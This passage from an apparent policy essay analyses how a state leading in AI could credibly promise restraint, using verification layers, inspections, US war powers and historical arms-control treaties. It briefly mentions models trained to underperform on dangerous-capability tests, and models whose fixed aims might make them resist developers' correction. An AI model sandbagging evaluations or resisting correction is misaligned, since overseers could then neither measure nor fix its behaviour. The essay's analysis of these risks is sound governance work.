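The designers would have to decide whether anyone could halt the penalty. If officials could halt it, a state with a decisive advantage might find a way to make them, but if nobody could, a false alarm might be disastrous. Suppose the mechanism has a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, and that this would mean a loss of 10 for the state. After eleven years, the chance of at least one mistake is 10.5% and the expected loss is about 1.05, slightly more than the loss from the preventive war it was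 meant to prevent. A temporary lock would do less harm if triggered by mistake, but it would also be a smaller penalty for a real attack.

An enemy could also cause a false alarm deliberately. Patell and Guest suggest that where a mechanism relies on radar or earthquake sensors, forging the signs of an attack may be easier than perfectly concealing a real one. The state would therefore want very strong evidence before the penalty took effect, while its rival would want the penalty to be certain and quick.

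### Six layers of verification

Under each of these measures, the rival has to check whether the state is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task according to whether a state has declared its computing. For declared work, inspectors must establish that a model came from the training process the state described and has the properties claimed for it. They must also rule out undeclared work, which a state could hide in a known data centre, in a secret one, or across many scattered chips. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

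Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | A dishonest supplier or an unsolved security problem |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Tampering, or computations that disguise their purpose |
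| **Analogue sensors** | Power meters help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, and trusted chips repeat part of it | Code and data designed to fool the repeat run |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report what they have seen | A small group of loyal accomplices |
| **Interviews** | Employees give inconsistent answers | Employees who lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | Good secrecy, or evidence that an agency cannot show to others |

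Suppose a company declares that a data centre is training a medical model, but the government secretly uses a third of its chips to design weapons. The power meters would show more activity than the medical work could explain. Network taps might pick up data that did not match that work, and any of the engineers might reveal the project. If the government instead put the weapons project in a secret data centre, the meters and taps at the declared site would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would then have to rely on employees, spies and records of where chips had gone. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to register chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that missing chips would be a warning sign.

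Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and think that a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. Their claim of independence is convincing between layers that rely on hardware and layers that rely on people, since a hidden flaw in a chip does not stop an engineer from reporting a crime. It is less convincing within each group. A secret project with a small and loyal staff might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and many spies. Network taps and analogue sensors would probably both need small groups of trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both layers.

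In the earlier example, three monitors that shared a blind spot caught 76% of violations, and no number of similar monitors could reach the 80% needed to deter an aggressive state. Adding three monitors with an unrelated blind spot would raise the figure to 94%. A rival should therefore insist on at least one strong hardware layer and one strong layer based on people before it pays for a second of either kind.

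The layers based on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), reach a similar conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that treaties have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, they think a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable. Many other agreements, such as those to pool resources for a shared project, are verifiable now.

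They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules for these weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies keep the details of them secret. This makes a promise of restraint harder to make credible. Beijing might be able to check how an American company had trained a model long before it could check what the model was doing inside an American drone.

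### Proving that something does not exist

Harack and colleagues also point out that it is easier for a state to prove that it has a certain AI system than to prove that it doesn't. It can demonstrate a system it has, but to prove that it has no such system, it must account for every place where one could be, and a single secret data centre is enough to make the claim false.

An unsuccessful search does provide some reassurance. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States has a secret project, and that its inspectors would find one 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

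$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 4.8\%.$$

If every such project would lead to exploitation, this would be enough for a rival that attacks only if the risk exceeds 10%, but not for one that attacks at 1%. Repeating the same search might not help the more fearful rival, because a project hidden well enough to escape the first search might escape every later one.

AI is especially hard to search for. Arms inspectors can count missile silos, but a copy of an AI model fits on ordinary storage drives. Chips are easier to find, but a hidden project may need fewer of them each year. If better algorithms halved the number needed annually, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years, too few for a scheme designed to detect the use of thousands.

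### Access can expose weaknesses

Giving inspectors more access involves a trade-off between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see how to hurt it. In an AI data centre, an inspector could learn the design of a valuable model, the software's weak points or the location of the power supply. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that this trade-off has undermined arms control agreements.

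The security a state loses to inspections can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose the rival requires inspections that catch at least 80% of violations, and the strong state will give up at most 1 unit of security to avoid a preventive war. Reading the strong state's electricity meters reduces its security by only 0.2 but catches half of violations, which is too few for the rival. Full access to its buildings, staff and code catches 90% but reduces its security by 1.5, which is worse for the strong state than the war.

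Inspections could even make an attack more tempting. If Beijing learned from visits to American data centres how to disable them by sabotage, it would have less to lose from a preventive attack. In the earlier example, the rival attacked if it saw a risk of exploitation above 10%. If it expected to lose half as much by attacking, it would attack at any risk above 5%. The inspections would then have to halve the rival's estimate of the risk just to offset this effect.

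Privacy-preserving checks are meant to give inspectors an answer without revealing the information behind it. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without revealing the inputs. China might supply a secret test of whether a model would help to disable another country's nuclear forces, and the United States might supply the model. The data centre would run the test and report only whether the model had passed. China would not see the model, and American engineers could not train it to pass that particular test because they would not see the test. If such a check caught 85% of violations and reduced the strong state's payoff by 0.4, the agreement in the example would become possible.

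Some of the technology already exists in a weaker form. Chip makers sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip is working on it and can certify which software is running. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread across several AI chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. They also described private efforts to use confidential computing to assure customers that nobody had put a backdoor in an AI model. A check between Washington and Beijing would have to withstand the best engineers either government could hire, whereas commercial products face ordinary criminals and dishonest employees.

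Even if the engineering succeeded, these checks would have two gaps. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues describe protecting the tests against this as a very difficult open problem. Privacy protections also keep inspectors from noticing things they did not think to ask about. An inspector walking around a laboratory may come across an unexpected machine, but one who receives only a "pass" or "fail" from a computer would not learn of it.

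### Successors and ordinary weapons

A model could follow every rule and still help its government escape them. AI systems already help develop newer ones, so a model that refused to plan a conquest might help build one that would plan it. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each model may work only on successors that inherit the same restrictions, including this rule. The restrictions would have to survive many generations of models. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing them on intact, they would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

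The government could also use a compliant model's inventions. An AI system that improved sensors for studying ocean life might help the navy find enemy submarines, and the sensors would work without the AI once they were built. To prevent this, developers would have to bar their models from a lot of useful science. That would be expensive, and it would make restraint less attractive to the leading state, which could otherwise keep the other benefits of its lead.

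### The danger of a lock that works

A perfectly reliable limit would have its own dangers. Developers may need to change an AI system's aims if it begins to behave dangerously, and a system that resisted all changes to its respect for sovereignty might resist that correction too. Patell and Guest add that a technique for making good principles permanent in AI would work equally well for bad ones. A government could use it to make every AI system in the country loyal to the ruling party.

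AI systems that bind a state to a threat could also make a crisis worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave people with no way out when the stakes are high. Washington might hope to use such technology to make a promise of peace believable, but Beijing could use the same kind of technology to guarantee retaliation unless Washington made a concession.

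Requiring both governments to approve changes would be a compromise, since neither could remove the limits alone but together they could correct a mistake. However, each could also veto a necessary repair. If American engineers discovered a dangerous fault in a restricted system, Beijing could demand concessions before letting them fix it, or refuse because it suspected a trick.

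## Can a state's own institutions tie its hands?

Laws are easier to correct than limits built into machines, but also easier to repeal or ignore. A government that promises restraint by law therefore needs someone outside its control who can hold it to the promise. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a decision can be made. A legislature that has to approve every war is a veto player, provided the president actually waits for its approval.

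### Kings and their creditors

The best-known evidence that veto players make promises believable comes from England after the revolution of 1688. Lenders had good reason to distrust the king before then, because in 1672 Charles II had stopped payments to bankers who had lent him more than £1 million. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that the revolution solved this problem by making the king depend on Parliament. He could no longer raise taxes or suspend laws without its consent, and he gradually lost the power to dismiss judges who ruled against him.

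Lenders responded quickly. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% later in the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s, even though heavy borrowing usually raises interest rates. Parliament's control had made the state stronger by allowing it to borrow enough to fight long wars against France.

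Later scholars have doubted parts of this story. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in private investors' earnings on land that property became safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and depended heavily on war. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the party closest to them, the Whigs, controlled Parliament. If he is right, the power to block a default reassured lenders only when its holders wanted to use it.

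This is a serious problem for a promise to a foreign rival. English lenders voted for Parliament and sat in it, but nobody in Congress represents China. Suppose, as before, that the rival sees a 15% risk of exploitation and attacks if the risk is above 10%. Let $b$ be the chance that Congress would refuse an aggressive president's request to exploit the advantage, and $o$ the chance that the president would obey. The risk becomes

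$$0.15 \times (1 - b\,o).$$

If Congress refused half the time, the president would have to obey at least two-thirds of those refusals for the rival to wait. If Congress refused only 30% of the time, even perfect obedience would leave a risk of 10.5%, and the rival would attack.

### Binding a leading state abroad

Foreign governments can also restrain a powerful state if it gives them a say in its decisions. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the winners of great wars sometimes agree to this because they know their lead will fade. If a victor joins institutions that limit its power now, weaker states have less to fear from it, and in return they accept rules that will still favour it after its power declines. In his view, the United States made this bargain after 1945 through NATO and the new economic institutions. Its allies could lobby an unusually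 open government in Washington, and many of them wanted American troops to stay.

Realists reply that a great power obeys institutions only when doing so suits its interests. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the existing distribution of power. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, and it left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. On this view, western Europe accepted American leadership because it feared the Soviet Union more than it feared the United States.

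Ikenberry may well be right that binding institutions made American power less frightening to allies. But China has no vote in NATO, and allies who dislike China might not defend its independence. His argument also depends on the victor expecting to decline. A state that expected to keep a decisive advantage indefinitely would have no reason to accept limits now to protect itself later. It would have to bind itself earlier, while it was still unsure of gaining that advantage.

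### Appointments that a president can undo

Patell and Guest propose four changes to American institutions. The simplest is to appoint military and political leaders whose careers show that they care about other countries' sovereignty. This would matter most for the officials who oversee secret weapons, including the under secretaries of defense for policy, research, acquisition and intelligence. The Senate must confirm these officials, but the president can dismiss them without its consent. The type shift problem also applies to the officials.

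Recent dismissals show that such a record guarantees little. Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* reports that more than two dozen senior military and civilian defence officials have left early or lost their posts since Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025. Hegseth also plans to eliminate a fifth of the roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals by January 2027. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) notes that he describes these posts as redundant, while some members of Congress regard the earlier firings as politically motivated. If Beijing had relied on the officers who left, it would now have to start again with their successors, though nothing suggests that those who left were especially devoted to China's sovereignty.

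### Rules for the government's own AI

Patell and Guest next propose limits on how officials use AI. If American models had instructions to respect sovereignty, the government could adopt a public procedure for changing those instructions. It could also audit any model that had them removed and restrict access to as few people as possible. An official who wanted to misuse AI would then have to get past more people, though Patell and Guest expect this to make misuse only slightly harder. They add that spending money on making models follow instructions would be a weak signal, because developers want models to do that anyway.

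The main weakness is that the executive branch writes most of these rules for itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the deputy secretary can waive the directive's review process in cases of urgent military need. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days but does not need permission.

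Hegseth has made rules of this kind easier to set aside. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, published by the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself), describes a team that can waive any requirement that slows the adoption of AI, unless a statute imposes it. Hegseth also told officials in a January 2026 strategy memorandum that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow its intended aims. In these conditions, a restraint that existed only in department policy would probably not last long, though a statute would be harder to remove.

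Congress has passed one statute that Patell and Guest hoped could help. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Its tasks include proposing "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" against misuse. Patell and Guest suggest that it could use this opportunity to reaffirm respect for sovereignty or reject first strikes with AI-enabled weapons.

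The committee has so far given Beijing no evidence to rely on. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so the committee may already have been working. But the law gave it no staff or budget of its own, and nearly all its named members are senior defence officials, who also have to plan how to counter adversaries' AI. It must publish an unclassified report by 31 January 2027, and it ceases to exist at the end of that year. The committee cannot bind a later president, because it can only advise and will probably disband before any decisive advantage arrives.

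Another part of the act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research. A powerful model that a small team uses to design new weapons could be exempt on both grounds. The Pentagon's existing oversight office is also understaffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

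### Companies as a check on the government

A private supplier could in principle be another veto player. If an AI company refused to let the military use its models for conquest, the government would have to find another supplier or build its own models. But after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements for classified work with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*.

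President Trump went further in a memorandum of 5 June, which directs agencies to write contracts that bar companies from blocking, disabling or materially changing an AI system the government relies on. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The policy makes military sense, since no commander wants a supplier to switch off a system during a battle, but it also removes a check that might have reassured Beijing. The memorandum still requires AI systems to operate under the law, so the remaining protection depends on what the law forbids and who enforces it.

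Companies also change their own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic needed no outsider's consent because the pledge was its own, but it made the change openly, so its critics could see it. A government might feel the same pressure from a rival that was catching up, and could change a secret policy without telling anyone.

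### Secret weapons and covert action

The weapons that would frighten Beijing most might belong to Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. The law requires the Pentagon to report on these programs to Congress, but the defense secretary can "waive" a program, leaving information out of the reports and giving it to only four people on each relevant committee: the chair, the senior member of the other party, the staff director and a security manager. Most members of Congress could therefore vote on a war without knowing about the weapon that made it possible.

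Patell and Guest propose barring this waived status for weapons developed with AI, either through Pentagon policy or, more forcefully, by changing the statute. They also propose that the Pentagon declare it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programmes, take part in talks with rivals.

Their warning that new oversight could suggest new weapons were near also applies to changes to the autonomous weapons directive. The warning was stronger when Washington said less about its plans, but the Pentagon has since renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, talks publicly of maintaining American "dominance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Beijing would learn little about general American ambitions from another oversight rule, though a rule that identified a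 particular kind of weapon could still alarm it.

A president could also exploit an advantage through covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. An AI-run campaign to bring down a foreign government might be an example. By default, the president must notify the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving such an action and before it begins. But in "extraordinary circumstances", the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each house and on each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president can keep the notice this limited by telling the same eight people that the circumstances persist. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires an explanation only "in a timely fashion", and presidents and Congress have disagreed about what that means.

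Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day extension, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees if an operation might amount to a use of force. These changes would make it harder to keep Congress ignorant indefinitely, but none of them would require the president to obtain its consent.

### Who can stop a first strike?

Under the US Constitution, only Congress can declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also requires the president to report a use of force within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Presidents have found ways around these rules. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and Trump administration lawyers argued that strikes on Syria in 2018 were too limited to be a war in the constitutional sense. A first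 strike could also be over long before the 60-day limit.

Patell and Guest therefore want Congress to require consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. A more ambitious law would require Congress's approval. Members have introduced several such bills since 2014, but none has become law, and a reform could easily fail to cover AI. For example, the proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", or one that the president expected to last that long. If autonomous systems disabled a country's nuclear forces in an afternoon, the president could argue that the attack involved no members of the armed forces and lasted only hours. A better definition would depend on the harm to the target, regardless of who or what carried out the attack.

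The government has already used a similar argument. From September 2025, American forces destroyed boats in the Caribbean that the government said were carrying drugs. The Washington Post reported that November that the Justice Department had told Congress these attacks were not "hostilities", partly because drones carried out most of them and the targets could not endanger American personnel. On this reasoning, the law gives Congress no control over attacks on an enemy that cannot hit back.

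Congress has voted on whether to restrain the president in both of the larger conflicts with Iran. In June 2025, Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites without congressional approval, and the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to prevent further attacks. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much longer war. The Senate again voted 53 to 47 against stopping it, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). In April, the House of Representatives came within one vote of demanding a withdrawal.

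The House finally passed a resolution to end the war on 3 June. The Senate passed it 50 to 48 on 23 June, 115 days after the war began, a result The Washington Times (2026) attributes to the absence of two Republicans who would have voted against it. Trump ignored the resolution. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that the Senate reversed course on a separate measure the next day and narrowly rejected further resolutions in September and November.

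Trump could ignore the June resolution because it probably had no legal force. The 1973 law lets Congress order a withdrawal by a resolution that does not go to the president for signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot bind the executive in this way. Congress now has to pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore continue a war. Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even after their large victory in the November elections, the Democrats will fall far short of the votes to override a veto.

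In England after 1688, the king needed Parliament's agreement to raise new taxes, so a divided Parliament restrained him, whereas a divided Congress leaves the president free to fight. A law requiring Congress to approve any first strike in advance would let a divided Congress restrain the president too, but only if he obeyed it. By the time a court ruled on a violation, the rival might already have lost its independence.

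Congress still controls spending. It cut off money for military operations in Vietnam and Cambodia in 1973, Angola in 1976 and Somalia in 1993, according to a *War on the Rocks* article summarised in Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*. CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* reports that some Democrats want to do the same to the Iran war when government funding expires on 11 December, but that others doubt the war would end even if this caused a government shutdown. Spending limits work best against long wars, because a president who already had the weapons could carry out a one-day attack without asking for more money.

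More troubling for China, the same *War on the Rocks* article argues that Congress tolerates presidents who overstep their powers to maintain American dominance and resists those who seem to retreat from it. For example, Congress obstructed plans to withdraw troops from South Korea and Germany. If this is right, a stronger Congress might make an American withdrawal harder without making an attack on China much less likely. In the formula above, $b$ would be low even if $o$ were high.

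The Iran war is only a partial guide, because members of Congress might object more strongly to attacking a nuclear power that could kill their constituents. Voters did punish the president's party for an unpopular war, but they had endured months of high fuel prices. A decisive advantage would make possible a quick victory with little harm to Americans, which might not provoke the same anger.

### What a rival can see

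Beijing can observe some of these measures much more easily than others.

| Measure | What Beijing can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointments** | Officials' careers and dismissals | Their private advice, and how they would use far greater power |
| **Rules for government AI** | Published policies and contract terms | Classified uses of AI |
| **Oversight of secret programmes** | The law on who receives reports | The weapons, and whether officials reported them fully |
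| **War powers** | Votes, lawsuits and whether the president obeys | Covert action, and attacks still being planned |

American openness would make an effective law more reassuring, but it also lets Beijing watch existing laws fail. It saw a president disregard a vote of both houses in June. If the next Congress cut off money for the war and the president stopped fighting, Beijing would have better evidence that Congress can restrain him. The Pentagon could help by publishing more about its own rules. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that experts have urged the new Super Intelligence Office to release the kind of information its predecessor released.

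### Could China tie its own hands?

If China gained the advantage first, it would have even fewer domestic institutions that could reassure the United States. Its constitution gives the National People's Congress power over war and peace, but the full congress has never voted down a bill from the leadership. In 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The Communist Party commands the armed forces through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the courts also answer to the party.

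An authoritarian government can still have veto players. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats fear punishment by others in the ruling elite, so foreign governments can take their threats seriously. She expected this to work poorly when one person controls the elite's careers or when outsiders cannot see the elite's politics. China has moved closer to both conditions under Xi. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the military commission, and foreigners could only guess at the reasons.

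Xi's long rule may allow him to honour a personal promise for longer than an American president, who leaves after two terms at most. But no public rule determines who will succeed him, and his successor could discard the promise without a vote in parliament or a challenge in court. A Chinese promise would therefore have to rely more on measures outside the government's control, such as deposits held abroad or chips that both countries helped design.

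## Which past packages between rival states held, and which failed?

States have often combined partial measures to reassure one another, though none has yet had to make a promise about a decisive strategic advantage. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other between 1985 and 1991, and Germany accepted limits on its power when it unified in 1990. Both packages have lasted. The treaties the great powers signed in Washington in 1921 and 1922 collapsed in the 1930s, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to break down after three years. By contrast, the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, was a written assurance with little to back it up.

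Cases picked for their contrasts cannot establish a success rate. Each outcome also has a rival explanation, since changed interests, new leaders, or a powerful outsider may have led the states to keep or break their promises.

| Package | Who feared whom | What each measure covered | What held or broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argentina and Brazil, 1985–91** | Each feared that the other would build a nuclear bomb | Visits opened secret sites, common accounts tracked nuclear material, a joint agency checked the accounts, and international inspectors reassured outsiders | Still in force |
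| **German unification, 1990** | The Soviet Union, Poland, Britain and France feared a larger Germany | A troop cap limited the army, a weapons ban covered nuclear, biological and chemical arms, a border treaty ended claims on Polish land, and NATO tied German forces to allies | Still in force |
| **Washington treaties, 1921–22** | Japan feared American shipbuilding, and the United States and Britain feared Japanese expansion | Tonnage ratios limited fleets, a ban on new bases limited their reach, and political treaties covered China and the Pacific islands | Japan broke the treaty on China in 1931 and gave notice on the naval treaty in 1934 |
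| **Iran nuclear deal, 2015** | The United States, Europe and Israel feared an Iranian bomb, and Iran feared attack | Limits slowed any attempt to build a bomb, inspections exposed cheating, and the sanctions snapback punished it | The United States left in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits from 2019, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| **Budapest Memorandum, 1994** | Ukraine feared Russia | Written assurances covered borders and the use of force | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |

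### Argentina and Brazil

In the early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each had a secret programme to enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both also kept open the option of "peaceful" nuclear devices, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*. In 1985 a former Brazilian military minister told a newspaper that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990.

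*“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) describes how Argentina and Brazil built up their package. In November 1985, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil set up a joint commission on nuclear policy. They then visited the enrichment plants their countries had developed in secret, at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987 and at Iperó in Brazil in 1988. After these visits, neither government could hide its plant again. But a host chooses what to show, and the Brazilian armed forces still had a secret nuclear programme when Fernando Collor became president in 1990. He ended it, and that September he threw a spadeful of lime onto the intended test site in the Amazon.

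Later measures covered what the visits had missed. In November 1990, Argentina and Brazil created a common system of accounts for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991, they agreed to set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC, and gave up all nuclear explosives, because nobody can tell an explosive meant for peaceful use from a bomb. That December, they signed an agreement that brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

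The scientists who drafted the accounting system for Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear material expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Officials then realised that if an inspector found uranium missing, one government would in effect be accusing the other. They gave the task instead to an independent organisation, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which a Brazilian safeguards expert compared to cotton placed between two crystals. The International Atomic Energy Agency took three years to accept that ABACC could do the job. ABACC now carries out more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities.

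Better relations explain much of this success. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have to wait until the two countries had settled other disputes, including one over the Itaipu dam. They settled the dam dispute in 1979. Brazil then quietly helped Argentina in its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and afterwards both armies worried more about threats from outside the region than about each other. Civilian government also returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985.

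The return of democracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Pereira (2017) finds that military officials predominated in the first contacts, from 1979 to 1982. But Sarney's difficulties with his own armed forces delayed a permanent inspection system until he had left office. The package was therefore partly a result of the new friendship. Its own effect is easier to see in later years, when inspections continued even though Jair Bolsonaro and Alberto Fernández, and then Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei, traded insults in public. A president who wanted a bomb would have to evade or expel two sets of inspectors, and expelling them would alert the other country.

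### German unification

Germany in 1990 is the closest match to a state about to grow stronger. West Germany had about 63 million people and was preparing to absorb 16 million more. Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand, the leaders of Britain and France, had misgivings about unification. About a third of Poland's territory had been German before 1945, and the Poles wanted a firm promise that Germany would not ask for it back. The Soviet Union still had its army in East Germany, and since 1945 it had shared legal rights over Germany with the United States, Britain and France.

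The two German states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France signed a treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990. Its third article, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Two Plus Four Treaty on Germany* (1990), extended both German states' renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to the united country. It also recorded West Germany's commitment to reduce the united country's armed forces to 370,000 people within three to four years. Germany accepted its existing border with Poland in this treaty and again in a separate one with Poland that November, and it remained in NATO.

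Each measure addressed a danger that the others did not. Germany could still have built a nuclear bomb with its army limited to 370,000 soldiers, and it could have claimed Polish land even without nuclear weapons. Germany gave up that claim in the border treaty, but the treaty did not control what a later government would do with its army. NATO membership helped reduce that danger because German forces planned and trained with their allies and American troops stayed in the country.

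The Soviet Union let Germany stay in an alliance directed against it. American officials argued that a neutral Germany without American troops might be worse, since it might one day want nuclear weapons. The timing also helped, because the treaty linked the departure of Soviet troops, due by the end of 1994, to the German reductions. Moscow could therefore watch Germany reduce its forces while Soviet troops were still there.

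During the same negotiations, in February 1990, the American secretary of state, James Baker, also suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Historians still disagree about whether this was a promise. The final treaty barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but set no limit on NATO's growth beyond it, and in 1999 the alliance admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The treaty's ban has largely held, although in 2024 Russia complained that a new naval headquarters in Rostock, with staff from several NATO countries, broke it, and Germany replied that the headquarters was its own.

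There are good reasons to doubt that the treaty has restrained Germany. West Germany had already been a democracy for four decades and had first promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in 1954. German governments have also had little wish to exceed the treaty's troop limit. They saw no enemy and wanted to save money, so the armed forces shrank to about 180,000 people, less than half of what the treaty allows. The expansion that Germany planned after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would bring the forces to only about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035.

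The package probably did more to win Soviet consent in 1990 than to control Germany afterwards, and other factors also helped win that consent. The Soviet economy was failing, and Germany promised 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion towards the cost of the Soviet troops' stay and return. The increase in German power was also modest. Germany's population grew by a quarter, and all four powers it had to satisfy had nuclear weapons, so they could still have punished Germany if it had broken its word.

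### The Washington treaties

In 1921 the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, and Japan had recently launched the largest battleship in the world. President Warren Harding planned to negotiate patiently at first and then threaten a shipbuilding race if the other powers refused, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to stop building large warships and scrap some if the others did the same.

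The naval treaty of February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam and Japanese-held Formosa (now Taiwan).

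The limit on bases made the limit on ships acceptable to Japan. Japanese naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50% stronger than the defending one, and they therefore wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one. The Americans would then have been 43% stronger, which was too little for an attack. The treaty gave Japan only 60%, which left the Americans 67% stronger. But an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific, and without a well-equipped base at the other end it would arrive in worse condition. If the journey reduced its strength by a tenth, its margin would be

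$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} - 1 = 50\%,$$

which was only just enough. The tenth is an illustrative figure, but it explains how a restriction on docks and coastal guns could make up for missing battleships. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also recognised that Japan would gain from a smaller American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

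Two political treaties completed the package. The United States, Britain, France and Japan promised in the Four-Power Treaty to respect one another's Pacific islands and to confer about disputes. This treaty replaced Britain's alliance with Japan. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the four powers and five other states promised to respect China's independence and territory. Capistrano notes that Japanese historians generally regard the Washington treaties as interlocking. But neither political treaty set a penalty for breaking it.

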